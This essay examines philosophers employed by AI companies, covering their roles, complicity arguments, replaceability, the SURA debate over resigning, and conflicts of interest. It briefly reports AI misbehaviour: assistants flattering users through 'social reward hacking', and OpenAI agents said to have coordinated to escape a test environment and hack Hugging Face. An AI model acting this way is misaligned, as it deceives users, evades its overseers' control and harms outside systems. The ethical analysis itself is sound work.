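# Moral philosophers employed by AI companies: conflicts of interest, legitimacy and effects on safety

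## Which philosophers AI companies employ and what they do

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies employ people trained in philosophy. These philosophers study the ethics of their employers' systems, and several help decide how those systems should behave, such as what a chatbot should refuse to do or how far it should defer to its user. Critics of philosophers taking these jobs argue that the companies are building something dangerous and that employing a philosopher gives them respectability they have not earned. The philosophers have been compared to arsonists who moonlight as firefighters. Defenders answer that nobody can advise well on a system they know only from outside, and that somebody has to do the work.

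The dispute centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most important here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Much of what philosophers do for them is work on alignment, which means deciding what goals and values an AI system should have and getting it to pursue them. Engineers can make progress on getting a system to pursue given goals without settling any question in ethics, but choosing those goals and values is a problem in moral and political philosophy, and it is the main reason these companies employ philosophers.

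### From one philosopher to a small staff

Philosophers worked in AI long before chatbots. Cycorp, which set out to give computers common sense by writing it down as a vast store of logical statements, hired them for years as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, spent a year there after a PhD. He described the job in a comment on *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list that Daily Nous, the philosophy profession's main news site, keeps up to date. By his account, Cycorp wanted people who could put chains of reasoning into formal logic and was not looking for their views on right and wrong.

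The current role of philosophers at AI companies began with Iason Gabriel. In 2017 a friend suggested that Gabriel, then a 33-year-old political philosopher at Oxford who split the working year between teaching and international development, apply to DeepMind. Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, a profile for the Guardian, notes that this was not an obvious suggestion. Gabriel's job was to foresee the ethical consequences of a technology that colleagues were racing to build. For a time Gabriel was the only philosopher at any frontier developer, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of the Guardian profile.

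People who worried about AI in 2017 belonged to two research communities that had little to do with each other, and the division has lasted. AI safety centres on catastrophic or uncontrollable systems, such as a future superintelligence that turns against its makers. AI ethics centres on present harms, such as biased facial recognition, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Work that matters to one community can seem irrelevant to the other, since a plan for controlling a superintelligence does nothing for a person whom a camera has misidentified. Gabriel tried to bridge the two in a 2020 paper on values and alignment. He argued that getting a machine to follow a set of values is hard, but choosing the values is harder because people disagree deeply about them. Both communities have a stake in how those values are chosen.

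Amanda Askell, who also has a doctorate in philosophy, worked at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, where her job became shaping how Claude behaves. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, with the title "philosopher", to study whether machines could be conscious. IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* presented the appointment as a major shift in which DeepMind stopped treating ethics as an external concern, which is hard to reconcile with Gabriel's nine years on the staff. The job title was new, and the subject may have been too. In July 2026 Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, announced a move to Anthropic "to work on alignment and character", while continuing to teach at New York University.

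In May 2026 the magazine WIRED counted at least ten philosophers at Google DeepMind and four at Anthropic. Both companies declined to give figures. The Daily Nous list, first published that March, is consistent with that count. It names Askell, Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas "and probably others" at Google DeepMind. Lederman would make five at Anthropic, if nobody has left. The true number may well be higher, because at the end of June Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said of philosophers that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", though he gave no number, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

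Any count also depends on who qualifies as a "company philosopher". For this dispute, the relevant sense is a person trained in philosophy whom an AI developer employs to work on ethics, model behaviour or related questions. That excludes two people whom readers of the Daily Nous list proposed: Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, who has a doctorate from Goethe University, and Heather Whitney, a lawyer at Anthropic who completed all of a philosophy PhD except the dissertation.

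OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of "hundreds of moral philosophers" in connection with ChatGPT's rules, but there is no comparable list of philosophers on its staff. In April 2026, Liang wrote in *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were recruiting philosophers, while OpenAI continued to treat safety largely as an engineering challenge.

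### The kinds of work

These philosophers do different jobs, and the differences matter to almost every argument about them. One useful way to sort the jobs is by how closely each involves work on the model that customers use.

Gabriel does long-range research at Google DeepMind, where he now leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team. His speaker biography for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* lists the subjects of this work as value alignment, distributive justice, language ethics and human rights. The team mostly produces writing, including a 267-page report on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The report treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society at large. On this view, an assistant that learns to flatter people because its training rewards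 pleasing them has failed, even though users respond well to it. A user's approval is a poor guide to the user's interests, let alone anyone else's. Gabriel calls this failure "social reward hacking".

Even this research can affect a company's products. Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, and The Next Web, following the Guardian, partly credits Gabriel's work for this. Shevlin's question about consciousness has a less direct bearing on products, at least for now, since it is not obvious what a company would do differently because of it when releasing a model.

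The work closest to the product is shaping a model's character and drafting its constitution. A constitution is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave and why, which the developer uses in training. Other companies call theirs a model specification. Anthropic favours good judgement over rigid rules in its constitution, on the ground that rules fail to account for the complicated circumstances of moral choices. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, points out that Anthropic often declines in the document to tell Claude precisely what to do. This makes the drafting more philosophical than writing a list of prohibitions, which a company lawyer could do, because the drafters have to convey some idea of what good judgement is.

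Askell told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the aim is for Claude to behave as one would ideally want a person to behave in its position, if that person knew that millions of people might be listening. This includes being ethical and harmless, but also knowing when to be funny or caring, how to interpret people charitably, and how much to respect their ability to form their own opinions. Askell calls this a "rich sort of Aristotelian notion" of a good person, in contrast to a thin idea of ethics as avoiding wrongs. Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic’s Claude* reprints a long passage from the interview.

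In the same interview Askell said that Anthropic saw the character work from the outset as alignment and not as a product matter. That may well be the company's view, but the work is still closely tied to the product, because every customer who talks to Claude encounters its character, and Askell hopes that they enjoy talking to it. This is therefore the job in which a philosopher's judgements reach the public most directly, though experiments are needed to show how far a constitution really changes a model's behaviour. The University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026) reports an Irish Times interview in which Oisín Keohane, a philosophy lecturer at Dundee, said that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it".

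A third group, which includes Haas at Google DeepMind, tests models for moral competence. This is difficult because a model can give an acceptable answer to a moral question without weighing the relevant considerations, much as a student can memorise the answer to a sum. The Prindle Institute raises the same problem about Claude when it asks whether the model acts for reasons at all. Testers examine a model after others have shaped it, and the company decides how much weight to give their findings.

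Geoff Keeling, who has a philosophy doctorate from Bristol, works at Google on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system might have interests of its own that people could harm. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, it included about twenty pages on welfare in the system card, a technical account of how the models behave in tests. Eleos AI, an outside nonprofit run by the philosophers Robert Long and Patrick Butlin, carried out part of the assessment. Gus Skorburg, the philosopher who brought the document to the attention of Daily Nous, knew of no earlier assessment of the kind. In one set of experiments, the testers gave Claude a choice between doing a task and opting out. Claude preferred more than 90% of the tasks with a positive or neutral impact to opting out, and it avoided harmful ones. The results show consistent preferences in behaviour, but they do not settle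 whether Claude can feel pleasure or distress.

Policy work is further from the training of any particular model, but it may still be close to the company's commercial interests. Lisa Miracchi Titus, formerly a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is an AI policy manager at Meta.

Some philosophers do piecework for AI firms. Samuel Elgin, who calls this work light consultancy, described it in a comment on the Daily Nous list. Elgin gives the program a dilemma, usually a moral one, and asks what people ought to do and why. After a short exchange about the weak points in the program's argument, Elgin writes the firm an account of what was good and bad in the reasoning. A second reader, who gave only the name Elizabeth, reported doing the same work. The work is meant to train the programs to reason more rigorously, so these philosophers handle the product more directly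 than Gabriel's team does, though they have much less say over it. Elgin calls the programming "completely beyond me" and only evaluates arguments.

Philosophers who do piecework for AI companies, and academics whom the companies invite in to talk, are outside consultants rather than company philosophers in the strict sense. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Meghan Sullivan, a virtue ethicist at the University of Notre Dame, went to a two-day summit at Anthropic in March 2026 where Christian leaders discussed how Claude should respond to a user who is grieving or at risk of self-harm. Some people work at a company and a university at the same time. David Kinney, for example, was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while holding posts at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis.

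### How big the demand is

Much of the press coverage in 2026 described a boom in jobs for philosophers. *August/September 2026*, a news column by Steinbauer (2026) in the magazine Philosophy Now, had the headline "Jobs bonanza". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* opened with philosophy graduates earning six-figure salaries, and quoted the Economist's view that "there seems to be no shortage of work for philosophers of AI".

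In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, a guest post for Daily Nous, Aaron Kagan examined whether AI has opened up a new career path for philosophers. Kagan has a PhD in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google Search, Meta Reality Labs and other technology firms. The site's editors wrote in their introduction that AI companies are "sort of" hiring philosophers, and that the idea of a new career path is more complicated and less clear than news coverage suggests.

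The available figures support the qualification, mainly because so few of them are about AI companies. Brian Leiter complained in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), a post on Leiter Reports, his widely read blog about the philosophy profession, that nobody had produced actual numbers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had told the Economist that departures from philosophy departments amounted to a "haemorrhaging". Leiter called this obvious nonsense, saying that universities still have too few posts for everyone who finishes a philosophy doctorate and that only "a handful" are leaving academia to work in AI. WIRED's count of at least fourteen at two companies is much closer to Leiter's description than to Floridi's.

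More than 20% of advertisements for academic philosophy posts mention AI, according to Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026). The figure comes from Charles Lassiter of Gonzaga University, who, in *AI and jobs in academic philosophy*, used one of Anthropic's models to look for mentions of AI and related terms such as machine learning and robotics. It measures demand from universities, not AI companies, and a mention is a loose test of that demand. The introduction to the Daily Nous version, Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* (2026), adds that much of the visible activity around AI is "catch-up", as the subject draws level with older branches of applied philosophy such as bioethics.

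Unemployment rates are no better as evidence. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* repeats a comparison from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which 7% of computer science graduates were unemployed, against 5.1% of philosophy graduates. The rates cover graduates in every line of work, and a few dozen posts at AI companies could not have changed the gap.

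Those posts go to a narrow group. When Daily Nous (2026) discussed the New York Times article "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major", a reader, Max DuBoff, objected that the article conflated undergraduate and doctoral training, because it began with undergraduates but then described people who all seemed to have doctorates. A doctorate in the right subject is not enough either. A reader of the site's list of company philosophers, who was about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance and wanted to work for an AI firm, had found that most of the positions on offer required hands-on programming.

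## The argument that company philosophers share blame for the danger

Few company philosophers build the systems that critics fear, so most are closer to a firefighter on an arsonist's payroll than to an arsonist who moonlights as a firefighter. The comparison therefore amounts to a charge of complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that other people chiefly commit. A getaway driver, for example, is complicit in a robbery without entering the bank.

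Set out as an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. Frontier developers are creating a grave danger.
2. Company philosophers contribute to that danger, either through their labour or by lending the companies credibility.
3. Whatever the philosophers do to reduce the danger neither outweighs their contribution nor excuses it.
4. The philosophers know this, or know enough that they ought to.

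If all these premises are true, the philosophers share the blame. How large the danger is and what the philosophers know are questions of fact. Whether they contribute to the danger is mostly a factual question too, but it includes the moral question of whether someone contributes to a harm that would have happened anyway. The premise about mitigation also raises both a factual question and a moral one. Nobody can yet measure well whether a philosopher's good effects outweigh the bad ones, and no measurement could settle whether outweighing a harm excuses it.

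### The danger, and who knows about it

Many people outside the companies think the danger is grave. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These estimates are opinions and can't be checked against past cases. But the charge does not depend on an exact figure, because even a small risk would be too high, just as no regulator would license a chemical plant that had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the nearest town.

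Some critics, such as Crary (2026), are concerned instead with the present harms studied in AI ethics, including heavy energy use. Crary's talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, mainly criticises longtermism and academic longtermists such as Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, rather than company staff. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future should take priority. In Crary's view, it lets AI leaders treat present harms as small compared with an imagined future.

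Crary also doubts that language models are on course for general intelligence, because that would take agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. This is little reassurance about what the systems can do, since they may not need agency in this sense to organise an attack. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face, exchanging tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing.

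The point about present harms does not depend on that doubt, and it changes what would count as mitigation. A company philosopher could answer the AI safety community's version of the charge well but the AI ethics version poorly.

At least one company philosopher has acknowledged the danger in writing. Shortly before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. Carlsmith is probably not unusual in this. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade, according to Mudd (2026) in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. Other company philosophers may put the odds much lower,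 so the premise that they know of the danger has to be tested person by person.

Mudd suggests how people can believe such a thing and carry on. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. Someone can know that a series of events might kill everyone without that possibility becoming morally real to them. This explanation is plausible, but it is a weak excuse, especially for philosophers, who are trained to take the implications of a belief seriously.

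### What the philosophers contribute

Some company philosophers contribute through their ordinary work. Amanda Askell's work on Claude's character is part of what Anthropic sells, and revenue from Claude helps pay for the next, more powerful model. Research on distributive justice at Google DeepMind is much less closely connected to sales.

The critics say more about the credibility that philosophers lend to companies. The philosopher Mich Ciurria, in Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), argues that companies hire ethicists to give their projects a stamp of approval, while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. Philosophers can also make a product look more powerful than it is. In a passage from WIRED that Kottke reproduces, the worry is that their presence leads the public to think models have advanced far enough for serious people to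 ask about superintelligence and consciousness. That impression could matter to investors at least as much as a reputation for responsibility.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes the more serious accusation that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Anyone who fitted this description would be more than complicit, because they would be pursuing the dangerous goal themselves. The description does not fit Carlsmith, who thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence.

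### George the chemist

Even if company philosophers do contribute to the danger, they might reply that it would be greater without them. Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of this kind of reply in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival with no scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

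Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being, so they should tell George to accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams expected many people to doubt this answer. He explained that each person has a special responsibility for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. If George has to abandon his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that the efficient choice, he loses his integrity, because his actions no longer come from the commitments that make his life his own.

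A company philosopher has a better case for accepting the job than George in one respect, because the philosopher is hired to make the system safer, while George could do good in the laboratory only by working slowly. The philosopher's case is worse in two other respects. Hiring a philosopher can make a company look more respectable, whereas one more chemist does nothing for a weapons programme's reputation. Williams also stipulates that a zealous rival will take the job if George refuses, while the philosopher has to guess who else would get it. If Carlsmith had turned Anthropic down, the company would probably have looked for someone else who worries about AI and can write well about ethics, and that person might have differed little from Carlsmith.

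Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. The stakes in AI are far higher than nineteen lives, which makes it harder to justify refusing to take part on grounds of integrity. But Jim knows exactly what his shot will achieve, and no company philosopher has comparable knowledge of what a constitution will achieve.

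When applied to AI, the appeal to integrity also has the odd result of counting most strongly against philosophers who take the danger most seriously. They may also be the people a worried public would most want working at AI companies. George would betray his convictions by taking the job because he already opposes the weapons, but a philosopher who thinks AI is basically benign would betray nothing by working at a frontier developer.

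### Complicity without a duty to resign

Williams's cases are about what to do, but Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin deal directly with whether someone deserves blame in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and one of the book's main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide. Men who had carried out the killings controlled the camps and lived off the aid. Agencies had to choose between helping these men by staying and abandoning the other refugees by leaving.

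Lepora and Goodin hold that how much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, whether the accomplice acts voluntarily and knowingly, how large and central the contribution is, and whether the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Complicity always counts against an act, but the act can still be right all things considered, as the agencies' decision to stay may have been.

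These tests give mixed results for a company philosopher. The potential wrong could hardly be worse, but the developers do not intend a catastrophe, so their conduct is closer to reckless endangerment than to murder. The philosopher joins voluntarily and, in a case like Carlsmith's, with full knowledge of the risk. But the philosopher's contribution is small, and he or she does not share any aim of endangering people. This suggests that the philosopher deserves some blame, but much less than the company's leaders.

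It also means that a philosopher can share blame for the danger without having a duty to refuse the job. Showing that a philosopher is complicit is therefore not enough to show that they should resign, and a philosopher who shows that joining did more good than harm may still share the blame.

It is harder to say what an accomplice with good reasons owes. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, suggests an answer for the leaders of AI companies, who say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not confident about whether that makes building the technology moral, but he holds that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances". A staff philosopher has less power than a chief executive and so presumably a lesser duty, but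 it would be of the same kind. The philosopher would have to press for regulation or a pause as well as do the job well.

### Replaceability in numbers

Replaceability is the claim that declining a job changes little because someone else will do it. This is a poor defence against the charge of having contributed to the danger. Each member of a firing squad can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed the prisoner. Replaceability does, however, greatly affect how much a refusal would achieve.

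The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each day sooner that powerful AI arrives adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe, because regulators and safety researchers have less time to prepare. A philosopher who joins a frontier developer brings that arrival forward a little, by improving the product and making the company more attractive to recruits and investors. The philosopher's own work also lowers the risk. The total change in risk, in percentage points, is 0.01 times the number of days, minus that reduction. The table compares joining with leaving the post empty.

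| Assumed speed-up | Work lowers risk by 0.005 points | Work lowers risk by 0.03 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Risk rises by 0.005 points: decline | Risk falls by 0.02 points: join |
| 5 days | Risk rises by 0.045 points: decline | Risk rises by 0.02 points: decline |

A philosopher whose work lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points does more harm than good if it also speeds up development by more than three days. If the speed-up is one day, the work does more harm than good when it lowers the risk by less than 0.01 points. No one has measured either quantity, and two sensible people could easily place themselves in different cells of the table. Even 0.02 percentage points, or two chances in ten thousand, amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, which is why both sides can think that a single career matters.

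Take the philosopher who speeds things up by five days and lowers the risk by 0.03 points, for a net rise of 0.02 points. If this person declines the post, the company may hire a rival who causes the same speed-up but lowers the risk by only 0.02 points, for a net rise of 0.03. In that case, joining would have kept the risk 0.01 points lower. If *p* is the probability that the company hires the rival, joining changes the expected risk by 0.02 − 0.03*p* points compared with declining, so it lowers the expected risk only if *p* is above two-thirds.

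A company can probably find someone else to draft and test a constitution, but a well-known philosopher's reputation is harder to replace, because an unknown hire brings less of it. The argument that someone else would do the job anyway is therefore a better answer to the complaint about labour than to the complaint about credibility.

This kind of reasoning can also go wrong when many people use it. Suppose ten philosophers would each take the post, and each correctly believes that one of the others will accept if they decline. Each can justify accepting, yet in this example the risk ends up at least 0.02 points higher than if all ten had refused. Carlsmith considers a similar argument about companies, that each should stop racing because it wants all of them to stop. He replies that some developers would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so they would not match one company's restraint.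 This reply is less convincing for philosophers, because a small group of specialists, many of whom know one another, could probably agree to refuse more easily than competing companies in different countries could agree to stop.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where his work included research on the risk that AI systems would seek power. He left to help Anthropic design Claude's character and constitution. In defending the move, he concedes an unusual amount to the critics.

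He believes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build it. He sees only one viable justification for trying, which is that someone else may do it instead. George's older colleague makes the same argument about the laboratory.

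Carlsmith nevertheless judges Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, meaning that its benefits outweigh its harms when each is weighted by its probability. Frontier developers can do some useful things that outsiders cannot do as well, or at all. They can study the most capable models and publish what they find, demonstrate the models' frightening behaviour, set good industry practices, and speak with authority in favour of regulation or a pause. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

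That comparison is not strong evidence, and Carlsmith acknowledges its weaknesses. A fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic acting well even when doing so would severely damage its business, and he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

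Carlsmith does not think the question has to be settled before he can take the job. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. He points to people working on AI safety at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, and says it seems right for them to be there even if the company as a whole does harm. He recognises that a job with good consequences might still be wrong to take, and here he relies on what he calls a "reasonably strong intuition". This is the point that George's case most calls into question, and an intuition about people one knows is a weak answer to it.

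Carlsmith also questions the value of his particular job, because most of the risk of extinction from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their constitutions rather than from systems that obey a bad one. It is much harder to build an AI that obeys a rule against taking over the world than to write the rule. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. If the objection is right, the philosopher in the worked example belongs in the left-hand column with respect to extinction, however well the constitution is drafted. The constitution could still matter for less extreme harms.

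Carlsmith also worries that by joining Anthropic he will signal more approval of the company than he feels, and so lead people to trust it more than they should. He thinks some of this is inevitable. To limit it, he published his disagreements in a post before he started, and the terms of his job leave him mostly free to keep writing about AI. He expects to worry more about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and he might push harder for regulation. But he does not think the signal is entirely false, since he would be less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. The post probably does as much as one employee's statement can, but many more people will hear that Anthropic employs philosophers than will read a post of several thousand words.

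The post deals with money more briefly. Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic and acknowledged that it could distort his judgement.

### Working for restraint from inside or outside

Some critics think this sort of accounting makes a large omission by ignoring the other people a safety-minded employee attracts. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a letter of complaint to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose job board lists posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen argues that the companies use alignment work to look careful about safety, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit talented idealists, some of whom then build more powerful systems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Ellen had flagged and kept most of the others.

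Samin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, writing that OpenAI once attracted talent through its nonprofit structure and that Anthropic now does so by talking about safety while lobbying against regulation. Neither critic estimates how many engineers would have stayed away without this appeal, so it is hard to know how many days to add to the speed-up. Carlsmith accepts part of the criticism. He agrees that having so many safety-minded people at one company is a real problem, for instance because it encourages groupthink and may make people less willing to criticise Anthropic. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it.

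Ellen also quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic of Anthropic from within the AI safety community. Habryka describes Anthropic's plan as doing a great deal of research on capabilities to have a seat at the table when AI becomes really dangerous, and then being more careful than everyone else. That works only if Anthropic's leaders deserve trust. If they do not, the company has just added another competitor to an arms race. A philosopher who makes the leaders look trustworthy is therefore supporting the assumption that most needs checking.

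Other critics argue that the best way to reduce the danger is to restrain the companies, and that people can do this better from outside because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but replies that a pause is mostly useful for buying time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work. He adds that people inside can also promote restraint by getting a company to share evidence of danger or support regulation.

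In the autumn of 2026 this became a public argument about whether AI company staff in general should quit. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said on resigning that both companies were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety. Thompson wrote that the news led dozens of politicians around the world to call for new AI safety rules. The strategy of leaving and speaking out became known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and Alexander published a post against it.

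Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments. His second, explained in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Under this plan, those companies build as large a lead as they can, stop at the critical point, use the lead to work on safety, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. Good people therefore have a reason to stay and help those companies win.

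Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan that people have when they simply want their own side to dominate. Both groups believe that they are the good guys and so should get to powerful AI first. Buterin applies a version of the Golden Rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A race in which every competitor believes it is the responsible one fails that test. The objection also applies to any philosopher who joins a company because it is the best of the competitors.

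Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to, and ideally should tell others to stop as well. Mowshowitz also says that public resignations obviously work. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that they can attract attention, but politicians' calls for rules have not yet become rules. It also attracted attention because Coxon had been an insider, so his case supports joining and then leaving more than never joining.

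Resigning might be especially effective for a philosopher. If a philosopher's main contribution is credibility, quitting and explaining why withdraws that credibility and may turn it against the company, whereas an engineer's code stays with the company after the engineer leaves.

Employees can also push for changes without resigning. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if its rivals do not follow. A company would lose much less this way than by shutting down, so employees might have a better chance of persuading it to pause.

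It is harder to decide how long to stay and keep pushing. In a comment on Ellen's post, one reader defended taking even a "ceremonial" safety job, arguing that an insider can track what the company is doing, talk to its engineers over lunch, leave a written record of concerns and, if necessary, become a whistleblower. Ellen replied that these benefits depend on someone actually blowing the whistle, and asked, "If not now, when?" Carlsmith has said that he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so, and he does not say in his post what would show that the time had come.

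## Conflicts of interest: salary, equity and loyalty

Carlsmith will have to judge whether joining Anthropic was a mistake while he takes a salary from the company and has, or expects to have, equity in it. He accepts that this is a conflict of interest. Having a conflict of interest is a milder charge than complicity, because it doesn't require having done any harm, and it is also easier to prove.

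### What counts as a conflict

Many writers use a definition from a 1993 article in the New England Journal of Medicine by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. He distinguished a primary interest, which comes from a person's professional duties, from secondary interests such as money. A doctor's primary interest is the welfare of patients, and a researcher's is the validity of the research. A conflict of interest exists in conditions where judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Secondary interests, such as a doctor's pay, are usually legitimate, but they become a problem when they carry more weight in a professional decision than they should.

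In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine changed the definition of a conflict of interest in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The new definition refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, where the earlier wording used "tends". This is an improvement because it makes clear that a person with perfectly sound judgement can still have a conflict. A football referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict before the match starts, even if they go on to referee it fairly.

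A referee who favours their daughter's team, perhaps without noticing, is biased, and one who takes money from the team to award a penalty is corrupt. The committee similarly holds that once a gift or shareholding has distorted someone's judgement, the problem is no longer mainly a conflict of interest and may be misconduct.

The appearance of a conflict is harder to separate from a real one, because outsiders can rarely see anyone's motives and have to judge by the circumstances. The committee still opposes rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict, because they let uninformed suspicion count as a charge. A referee who happens to share a surname with a player, for example, has no conflict. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* quotes the World Health Organization's declaration form, which goes further and includes interests that others might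 reasonably perceive as affecting an expert's objectivity. But "reasonably" would still exclude the shared surname, so the two approaches probably give the same result in most cases.

Elliott, Resnik and Lipworth (2025), in *Subconscious value influences on science*, criticize Dennis Thompson's definition for leaving unclear whether an "interest" is something a person wants or something that is good for that person. They argue that it has to be something people want, because motivation is what matters in a conflict.

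The legal scholar Marc Rodwin raises a more important objection in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018). He argues that the law already had a clear concept of conflict of interest and that the newer definitions confuse it. In law, someone has a conflict of interest only if they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also an incentive or competing loyalty that encourages them to breach it. Without the obligation, they merely have conflicting interests, as everyone does. Rodwin worries that looser definitions will count every source of bias as a conflict, including a strongly held opinion. Brody's *Clarifying Conflict of Interest* also ties the concept to duty, and distinguishes breaching a duty from being tempted to breach it. The duty requirement is company philosophers' best defence, since it is not obvious that an employee has a duty to be impartial about their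 employer.

### Why sincere people have conflicts

To the National Academies committee, a conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation, not their character. People told they have one often reply that they would never let money affect their decisions, but the committee thinks this doesn't answer the charge. Outsiders cannot reliably discover someone's motives, and seriously trying to do so would be intrusive.

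People with a conflict of interest may not be able to tell how it affects their judgment. Elliott and colleagues review research on motivated cognition, in which people's wishes affect how they look for and weigh evidence, often without their knowledge. In experiments by the psychologist Don Moore and others, people who had been given a partisan role struggled to be impartial even when they tried. Small gifts from drug companies can affect what doctors prescribe, including doctors who deny it. Dozens of studies in medicine, nutrition and other fields have found links between who funds research and what it concludes. None of this evidence is about philosophers or AI companies, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly shares affect a company philosopher, but it gives us good reason not to assume that sincerity protects against bias.

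Careful reflection may not do much to correct the bias that a conflict of interest creates. Elliott and colleagues describe a scientist choosing between two interpretations of some data who tries to be objective by asking which data are more reliable. The scientist's wishes can influence that judgement too, and any further judgement made to check it. A philosopher deciding whether a model is safe enough to release faces the same problem, probably in a worse form, because ethics has few standard methods for limiting the range of defensible answers.

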